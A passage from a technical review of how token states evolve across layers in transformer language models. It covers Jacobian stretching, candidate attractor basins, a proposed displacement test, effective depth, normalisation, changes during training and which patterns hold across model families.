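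One of Fernando and Guitchounts' own experiments suggests that something like this happens in trained models. They split each Jacobian into its eigenvalues and a remainder, the *non-normal* part, which can amplify differences for a while even when every eigenvalue is below 1. With the non-normal part removed, the effective rank of Llama's stack was 45. It was 7 with that part at its trained strength and 2.5 at twice that strength. Over the same range, the overall size of the product grew by several orders of magnitude, so the funnel narrowed as the stack amplified differences more.

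These products combine averages over passages and, like the alignment measurements, leave out earlier tokens, so they don't follow any actual path. A displacement in a full text could behave differently.

### Stretching in Pythia during training

Farid measured the same kind of stretching with earlier tokens present, in two small Pythia models at several points during training. Each layer's exponent is the natural logarithm of the largest factor by which the layer can stretch a small difference, minus the logarithm of the growth in the state's length. The exponent for the whole stack uses the largest stretch over all layers together, divided by the number of layers, and does not correct for the state's growth.

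| Model | Average layer, start of training | Average layer, end | Whole stack, start | Whole stack, end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M (6 layers) | 0.75 | 2.32 | 0.87 | about 1.1 |
| Pythia-160M (12 layers) | 0.59 | 2.17 | 0.45 | 0.58 |

By the end of training, an average layer of Pythia-160M could stretch some difference to nearly nine times its size relative to the state, up from 1.8 times at the start. The stretching across the whole stack changed much less because the directions that successive layers stretch most became less aligned. Farid calls the stretching of the whole stack moderate, which is true per layer, but over twelve layers an exponent of 0.58 multiplies the most sensitive difference by about 1,000.

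This shows that not every difference shrinks across these stacks. It doesn't show what happens to a typical displacement, because the exponent describes only the most sensitive direction, and a random displacement has almost no component along it. That direction still matters for whether a state is an attractor, because a state where differences shrink along most directions but grow along one is a saddle. The measurements cover eight 16-token prompts in two small models.

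### Small displacements and separate basins

Experiments that test for basins also need to vary the size of the displacement. *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs* (2024) gradually moved the state after the first layer from one real state to another. The model's output barely changed over long stretches, then changed sharply at a boundary. Models with random weights showed no such regions, and the boundaries grew sharper with training and model size. Basins would produce this pattern, but the experiment measured the output, which could also remain stable if the state stayed displaced and the model ignored the difference.

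Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026), in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, measured the states instead. They rotated the last token's state at an early layer, which changes its direction but not its length:

h(α) = cos α · h + sin α · |h| · u,

where u is a vector of length one perpendicular to h. At the second-to-last layer, they measured the raw distance from the undisturbed state. In six open models, this distance stayed small up to some angle and then rose. Directions mattered too. In Gemma-2-9B, rotating the state along a direction for gender or wealth had a larger effect than rotating it by the same angle in a random direction. But they defined the edge of the flat region as half the largest distance reached, which locates the rise without showing whether the difference ever fell below the original displacement.

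The word "absorbed" can therefore be too strong for small displacements. When Jaca and colleagues slightly displaced a model's input vectors, the resulting difference in the middle layers was almost exactly proportional to the displacement (fitted exponent 0.993), so halving the displacement roughly halved the difference but did not remove it. Both results can hold if the distance rises slowly near a real state and quickly near a boundary, though the two experiments used different models and displaced different layers.

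*Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* (Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed evidence for basins. They rotated states in full circles in Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, passed every point of a circle through several blocks, and measured how much the blocks stretched each part of it. Stretching was low around real states and peaked about 90 degrees away. On circles through two real states, a ridge of high stretching separated them. Artificial states with the same average and covariance as real ones usually had no ridge between them. Ridge height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996, depending on the model.

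If there are many basins with ridges between them, a state that crosses a ridge should settle near other states on the far side, so a state's failure to return to the control path in the teleportation experiment wouldn't count against attractors. Finlayson and colleagues also changed the model's output by moving states across ridges. They moved states for English text at layer 16 towards the states for Chinese text, and chose the distance for each state so that it landed where stretching was lowest. On general web text, the most likely next token was then Chinese 77.9% of the time, compared with 74.8% for the best fixed distance. The gain is small, but it shows that the ridges help predict what the model will do.

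The measurements don't yet show that real states attract their neighbours, because stretching near real states is low only relative to their surroundings. If blocks stretch differences by a factor of 1.2 near a real state and by 3 at the ridge, the plot shows a basin even though every pair of states moves apart. The evidence for return is less direct. In many layers, artificial states became shorter while real ones grew, and over later layers the artificial states' growth rate approached that of real states. Finlayson and colleagues interpret this as movement into regions where real states lie, but two states can grow at the same rate while staying far apart.

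### A fair displacement test

A better test would keep the text and all other tokens fixed, displace the last token's state, and record the difference between the two runs after every later block. It needs several choices:

1. *Size.* Measure the typical distance between the last-token states of different texts at the chosen layer. Use displacements of, say, 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of that distance. For a state of length |h|, rotating by α moves it by 2|h| sin(α/2), so a state 28 units long moves 10 units when it turns by 20.6 degrees.
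2. *Direction.* Compare displacements towards real states from other texts with random directions of equal length. Purely random directions mostly point where real states never vary. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim therefore also use the average of 30 differences between randomly paired real states, which has no particular meaning but points where real states do vary.
3. *Depth.* Displace the state at several layers, leaving at least six blocks for recovery. Stop measuring at the second-to-last block, because the last one often behaves differently.
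4. *Precision.* Use 32-bit numbers. Jaca and colleagues found that with 16-bit numbers, rounding errors swamp very small displacements.
5. *Baseline.* Repeat everything with random weights, and include the simplest baseline, in which later blocks ignore the displacement and the raw distance never changes.

The distance should appear both raw and relative to the length of the undisturbed state. Over the last eight blocks of the instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B, where the median state grows from 28 to 74 units, a displacement of 10 units could behave in several ways:

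| Effect of later blocks on the difference | Raw distance | Distance relative to state length |
|---|---|---|
| They ignore it | 10 → 10 | 0.36 → 0.14 |
| They stretch it by half | 10 → 15 | 0.36 → 0.20 |
| They stretch it as much as the state | 10 → 26 | 0.36 → 0.36 |
| They pull the path back | 10 → 4 | 0.36 → 0.05 |

The relative distance falls in three of the four cases, although the path returns in only one. It is still worth reporting because it is closer than the raw distance to what the next block responds to. The raw distance is the decisive test for an attractor. It should fall below its starting value for small displacements in every direction, but not for large ones.

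To find out which part of the block corrects the displacement, one can repeat the displaced run with attention's outputs fixed to their values from the undisturbed run. Any remaining return must come from the feed-forward networks, which Finlayson and colleagues believe do most of the correcting.

The test could also have a mixed outcome, in which the blocks shrink small random displacements but preserve small displacements towards real states from similar texts. The model would then be removing noise while keeping differences in content. The attractor would be a surface on which states can stay anywhere, so a path displaced along it need not return.

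## Checking which patterns hold across models, sizes and training

A displacement test on one model can't show whether other models behave the same way. A pattern in Llama 3.1 8B might come from learning to predict text, from the way transformers add vectors, or from one company's design choices. Repeating a measurement on more models helps distinguish these causes if the results are comparable.

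### Making two models comparable

Models split text into tokens differently, so comparisons across models have to use the same documents. Song and colleagues used 96 long documents (32 books, 32 scientific papers and 32 government reports) and gave each model the first 16,384 tokens of each, except Pythia-1.4B, which accepts only 2,048. Pythia's token representations vary in about 27 effective directions within a document, compared with 117 for the other models, and some of this gap may come from its shorter input.

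To be comparable, measurements should be taken at the same point in every model, after whole blocks and before the final normalisation, and should leave out tokens with massive activations. Song and colleagues drop the first 16 positions, the last one, and any token whose state has a norm more than eight times the median.

When depth is measured as a fraction of a model's layers, layer 8 of 32 corresponds to layer 16 of 64. But some patterns take up a fixed number of layers at either end, so the write-up should also give layer counts from both ends.

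To correct for the number of layers, a line-shape score should be divided by √L, the score that unrelated steps would get in a model with L layers.

One random-weight control per architecture is enough. When Gahtan and colleagues repeated a control with five random seeds, their score changed by only about 0.0002. The scale of the random weights matters much more than the seed, so the control should use the architecture's default scale. Among the 156 untrained runs of Song and colleagues, 58 mostly collapsed towards a few directions, 90 mostly went to the region where documents are hard to tell apart, and 8 ended up where trained models do.

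Song and colleagues measured eight trained models from five families, but five of them are Qwen models. Lombardo and colleagues used eight models from only two families. Taking the median within each family before comparing families keeps similar models from counting as independent evidence.

### Steps shrink as models get deeper

Gahtan and colleagues ran 10,000 web passages through six models, averaged the states of all tokens in each passage, and divided the length of each step between layers by the length of the state after it. Averaged over layers, this ratio was 0.54 in a 12-layer model and 0.18 in a 64-layer one.

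In a random walk, the state after l unrelated steps of equal length is √l steps long, so the ratio is 1/√l. For comparison, the last column gives the average of 1/√l over all layers.

| Model | Layers | Measured ratio | Random walk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 12 | 0.54 | 0.47 |
| OLMo-2-1B | 16 | 0.50 | 0.42 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | 32 | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 32 | 0.37 | 0.31 |
| OLMo-2-13B | 40 | 0.29 | 0.28 |
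| Qwen3.5-27B | 64 | 0.18 | 0.23 |

Adding vectors therefore explains much of the decline. The random walk's ratio halves, while the measured one falls to a third.

The decline can be steeper within one family. In *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar*, the average turn of the state in the middle layers of Pythia models fell roughly in inverse proportion to the number of layers. Doubling the depth would therefore roughly halve the average turn, whereas in a random walk the turn would shrink by a factor of only about 1.4.

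Deeper models take smaller steps throughout, which fits two explanations better than the idea that layers build ever more abstract features. The layers could follow one smooth path in finer increments, or each could do the same job roughly, with their errors partly cancelling. If layers built ever more abstract features, a deeper model would start like a shallower one and add new kinds of steps later.

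To tell these apart, the researchers trained small networks with 6 to 48 layers to imitate a network with 128. When all layers of the larger network had the same weights, which made its paths smooth, the part of the error that depends on depth fell in proportion to 1/depth³ once training had converged. When its layers had independent random weights, that error fell in proportion to 1/depth, and the small networks took even steps at nearly right angles to one another, as language models do. In about 200 data points from DeepMind's Chinchilla models, the depth-dependent part of the loss fell as depth to the power −1.2 (± 0.3). This favours the explanation that errors cancel, although the fitted formula has seven free parameters and other mechanisms could give a similar exponent.

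### Effective depth

Gahtan and colleagues call the score they compute from the similarity between layers the *effective depth*,

D = L / (1 + 2 Σ (1 − k/L) ρ(k)),

where k runs from 1 to L − 1 and ρ(k) is the average similarity between states k layers apart. D is 1 if all layers have similar states and L if their states are all unrelated. The similarity measure is centred kernel alignment,

CKA(H, H′) = |H′ᵀH|² / ( |HᵀH| |H′ᵀH′| ),

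where H and H′ hold the states of two layers, with one row per passage and the layer's mean subtracted. CKA is 1 if both layers arrange the passages in the same way relative to one another, even if one arrangement is a rotated copy of the other.

Unrelated updates alone give D = 2L/(L + 1), where L is the number of layers. D is 28% below this value for Pythia-70M, which has 6 layers, and 32% below it for Qwen3.5-27B, which has 64. Because 2L/(L + 1) never reaches 2, dividing D by L gives smaller values for deeper models even when their updates are unrelated. The result is 0.205 for Pythia-70M and 0.021 for Qwen3.5-27B, which makes the larger model seem to use a tenth as much of its depth.

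If training caused the correlated updates behind this shortfall, models with random weights would not show it. The values that Gahtan and colleagues published for random weights give these shortfalls:

| Model | Random weights | Trained | Trained, each token rescaled to length one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 43% | 23% | 41% |
| OLMo-2-7B | 40% | 39% | 41% |
| OLMo-2-13B | 41% | 40% | 40% |
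| Qwen3.5-4B | 23% | 42% | 45% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 27% | 39% | 44% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 29% | 31% | 44% |

The shortfall is already present in untrained models. Training increases it in Qwen3.5, decreases it in Llama and barely changes it in OLMo-2, so the shortfall is poor evidence that training aligns the steps.

Correlated steps can also be perpendicular. Suppose one layer measures how much each passage sounds like legal text and writes the number along one direction, and the next layer writes the same number along a perpendicular direction. The two steps are at 90 degrees to each other, but their CKA is 1. Blocks with random weights could produce such steps because neighbouring blocks read nearly the same state. The shortfall is compatible with the nearly perpendicular steps that other studies found.

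Differences between model families can also be misleading. Among the trained models, the shortfall is 21–24% in Llama and Mistral and 40–41% in OLMo-2, while Gemma-3-12B exceeds the reference by 17%. When Gahtan and colleagues rescaled every token's vector to length one before averaging, the shortfall was 38–45% in 13 of the 16 models and 30–35% in the other three. Much of the difference between families therefore came from a few very long vectors. The first token's state is up to 310 times the typical length in Llama 3.1 8B, but only 1.5 times in the two larger OLMo-2 models.

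### Normalisation and the growth of the state

Llama, Mistral and Qwen normalise the input to each part of a block, OLMo-2 normalises the output, and Gemma 3 normalises both. Figliolia and Millidge argue that the state can grow in length in all three designs. Normalising the output fixes its length, but the learned gains then rescale it.

Gahtan and colleagues removed the output normalisation from trained Gemma 3 models. The 12B model went from 17% above the reference to 48% below it. Its weights had adapted to the normalisation, so this doesn't show how a Gemma trained without it would behave. When they briefly trained a small Gemma with and without output normalisation, both versions were about 41% below the reference.

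Two groups have changed how the state grows, in opposite ways. In the models of Figliolia and Millidge, which track the state's length separately, layers contribute about equally at all depths, and attention is less prone to collect on uninformative tokens. In *LayerRoPE* (2026), the state grows more than usual. The paper found that the normalisation gains of 16 pretrained models get larger and change direction steadily with depth, with about 99% of the entries following one shared pattern. It then trained models that generate these gains from a single shared vector and a few numbers per layer. These models damp what each block reads and amplify what it writes, so their states have 4 to 100 times the usual variance, or 2 to 10 times the usual length.

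The *LayerRoPE* models, with up to 512 layers, also reach a lower loss than standard ones, so growth in the state's length doesn't seem harmful either. Both designs give each block better control over how much its output changes the state, which may matter more than the state's length. Rising raw speed and falling relative speed are features of the standard design, and later designs may not show them.

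### What training adds, and when

EleutherAI and the Allen Institute for AI have published training checkpoints for their Pythia and OLMo models, which can be used to check when each pattern appears.

The earliest change comes within the first 0.4% of training. Song and colleagues model the movement of their two document statistics as

v(l+1) = α v(l) + F(x(l)) + noise,

where x holds the logarithms of the two statistics after a layer, v is their change from one layer to the next, F depends only on x, and α is the share of one layer's movement that carries over into the next. Untrained networks have an α of 0.29 and trained ones about 0, so in trained models the current position predicts the next movement as well as the path's history does.

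In Pythia-1.4B, α dropped to near 0 between updates 256 and 512, after about half a billion to a billion tokens, and nearly all late-layer states moved into the region where the states of trained models stay. The states were also in that region at update 0, but α still had its untrained value, so they were only passing through. The pull towards the region's centre appeared gradually after this switch. Song and colleagues call the switch a phase transition, a strong term for a change between two neighbouring checkpoints of one training run.

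Other patterns take much longer to appear. In OLMo 3 7B, Fernando and Guitchounts tested whether blocks amplify small changes more in entries of the state that are linked to several groups of correlated entries than in other entries. Blocks did so in none of the 32 layers at the start of training, in 14 after a third of training, and in 24 at the end. In Pythia-12B, the growth of state length across layers became closer to exponential during training.

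The jump at the last layer also develops gradually during training, as the checkpoints of Pythia-12B and OLMo-7B showed. *Suppressing Final Layer Hidden State Jumps in Transformer Pretraining* shows with smaller models that the number of updates alone doesn't determine the jump's size. OLMo-1B had a jump rate of 6.1 after about 150,000 updates, while Pythia-1B finished training with a rate of 11.2 after fewer updates. The jump also appears in a Llama variant trained to predict the next token at every layer.

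The shortfall in effective depth changes differently during training in different models. In the OLMo-2 models, it stays near 40% from the earliest trained checkpoints to the end of training. In Pythia-1.4B, it falls from 44% after 2 billion training tokens to 26% after 300 billion. Rescaling the token vectors of the finished Pythia model brings the shortfall back to 42%, so the fall may reflect a growing number of long vectors rather than a change in how the updates relate to one another.

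Instruction tuning seems to change these measures very little. The tuned and base versions of Qwen3.5-0.8B, Qwen3.5-4B and Llama 3.1 8B differ by at most 0.002 in effective depth per layer. This is weak evidence, because in some architectures even replacing the trained weights with random ones changes this score by only 0.001. The jump rate is more informative because training changes it a lot. In a 3.4-billion-parameter model, it was 5.21 before instruction tuning and 5.14 afterwards. This is evidence against Sarfati and colleagues' suggestion that fine-tuning causes the unusual last layer in Mistral and Llama 3.2, though the result comes from only one model and one kind of tuning.

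### Do models pass through the same phases?

Several groups divide the layers into stages. Lad, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, deleted and swapped whole layers and proposed four stages. In their account, the model joins word fragments into words, builds features from the context, turns these into candidate predictions, and then removes features that only add noise. *Do Transformers Use their Depth Adaptively?* (2026) summarises a rival account with three stages, in which the model mixes in context, compresses it and then refines it for the task.

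Lombardo and colleagues located phases more precisely in eight Qwen2.5 and OLMo-2 models. For each layer, they trained a *lens*, a linear map that reads the next-token prediction from the state. They then compared the directions that the lenses of neighbouring layers rely on. On average, the similarity between these directions rose over the first 20% of the layers, levelled off for the next 59% and fell over the last 21%. During the fall, steps pointed along the state most strongly and became up to ten times longer.

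Their method would divide almost any smooth hump into three phases. It splits the curve in the middle and, in each half, places a boundary where the curve rises furthest above a straight line between that half's ends. On a parabola, which has no phases, the boundaries would fall at 25% and 75% of the depth. On a flatter hump, 1 − u⁴ with u running from −1 to 1, they would fall at 18.5% and 81.5%. The measured average for each boundary, 20% for the first and 79% for the second, lies between the values for these two curves.

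How the phase boundaries change with model size is better evidence. If the curve kept its shape, the rise and the fall would each stay at about a fifth of the layers, gaining about 20 for every 100 added. In Qwen2.5, 100 extra layers would add only 11 to the rise and none to the fall. If a 28-layer model has six layers in the rise and six in the fall, a 64-layer model would have about ten (16%) in the rise and six (9%) in the fall. In OLMo-2, the rise gains 26 layers per 100, slightly more than it would at a constant share, and the fall gains 11.

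Other measurements put the boundaries elsewhere.

| Measurement | End of the early phase | Start of the late phase |
|---|---|---|
| Angular speed (*Inverse Depth Scaling*) | After the first layer | At the last layer |
| Document statistics (Song and colleagues) | 11% | None |
| Distortion of small differences in Llama 3.1 8B (Fernando and Guitchounts) | 16% | 62% |
| Directions used by the lens (Lombardo and colleagues) | 20% | 79% |
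| Relative speed in Llama 3.1 70B (Csordás and colleagues) | None | About 50% |

Where researchers find an early phase, it ends within the first fifth of the layers. The late phase begins anywhere from the middle of the model to the last layer, so the term covers different layers in different studies.

Lad and colleagues' stages are harder to place because they are defined by function. Lad and colleagues report little progress towards the next token while the model builds features, but how much progress a model seems to make in its middle layers depends on how one reads the state. Lombardo and colleagues found that the lens already ranks the model's final choice first at about 30% of positions after one layer, and at 56% during the plateau. With the model's own unembedding applied to the same states, the figures were about 1% early on and 3–10% during the plateau.

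### Which patterns hold

In the table below, a pattern is *robust* if it appears in at least three model families and a control shows that it isn't just a result of adding vectors. It is *conditional* if it depends on the model's design or on how one measures it, and *single-study* if the main evidence for it comes from one research group.

| Pattern | Models and families | Control | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
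| State length grows with depth | More than 30 models, many related to Llama 2 | Closer to exponential in trained than in untrained models | Conditional: some EleutherAI models have flat or shrinking stretches, and a different design removes it |
| Small turns in the middle, large ones at both ends | More than 10 models, 6 families | None for the first turn, which short embeddings could explain | Conditional: OPT lacks the large last turn |
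| Jump at or near the last layer | 8 open models plus Pythia and OLMo checkpoints, 6 families | Grows during training and appears on three text collections | Robust, though a training penalty removes it |
| Steps partly aligned | More than 30 models in one study, 16 in another | Straighter than with random weights, but effective depth shows no consistent difference | Conditional on the measure |
| Low-dimensional bundles | 9 models in 6 families for tokens of one document; mainly GPT-2 for bundles of paths | Most random-weight runs leave the region | Conditional: 27 to 117 effective directions |
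| Late convergence | 8 models, 5 families, document statistics only | Deviations grow with random weights | Single-study |
| Return after displacement | 1 model for return itself | No comparison with random states at equal distance | Single-study |

Agreement across model families is weaker evidence than the number of families suggests, because developers train on overlapping web text and copy one another's designs. Song and colleagues found that the late-layer positions of their eight trained models typically differed from the group's average by a factor of only 1.2. For untrained models with the same type of initialisation but different architectures, the factor was between 2 and 25. Training evidently makes models more alike, but some of this could come from shared data.

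Almost all the models in the table are dense, meaning every token passes through the same feed-forward weights. In a mixture-of-experts model, each block has many feed-forward networks, and a small router sends each token to a few of them. Lombardo and colleagues leave mixture-of-experts models to future work. Furuya and Tanimura included one in their tests, OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, but did not measure its turning angles or test whether its paths converge.

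Token paths could behave differently in mixture-of-experts models. If two nearly identical states fall on either side of a router's threshold, different networks process them and the gap between them can widen suddenly. A Jacobian computed on one side of the threshold would miss this jump. Measurements of convergence and displacement therefore most need repeating on these models.
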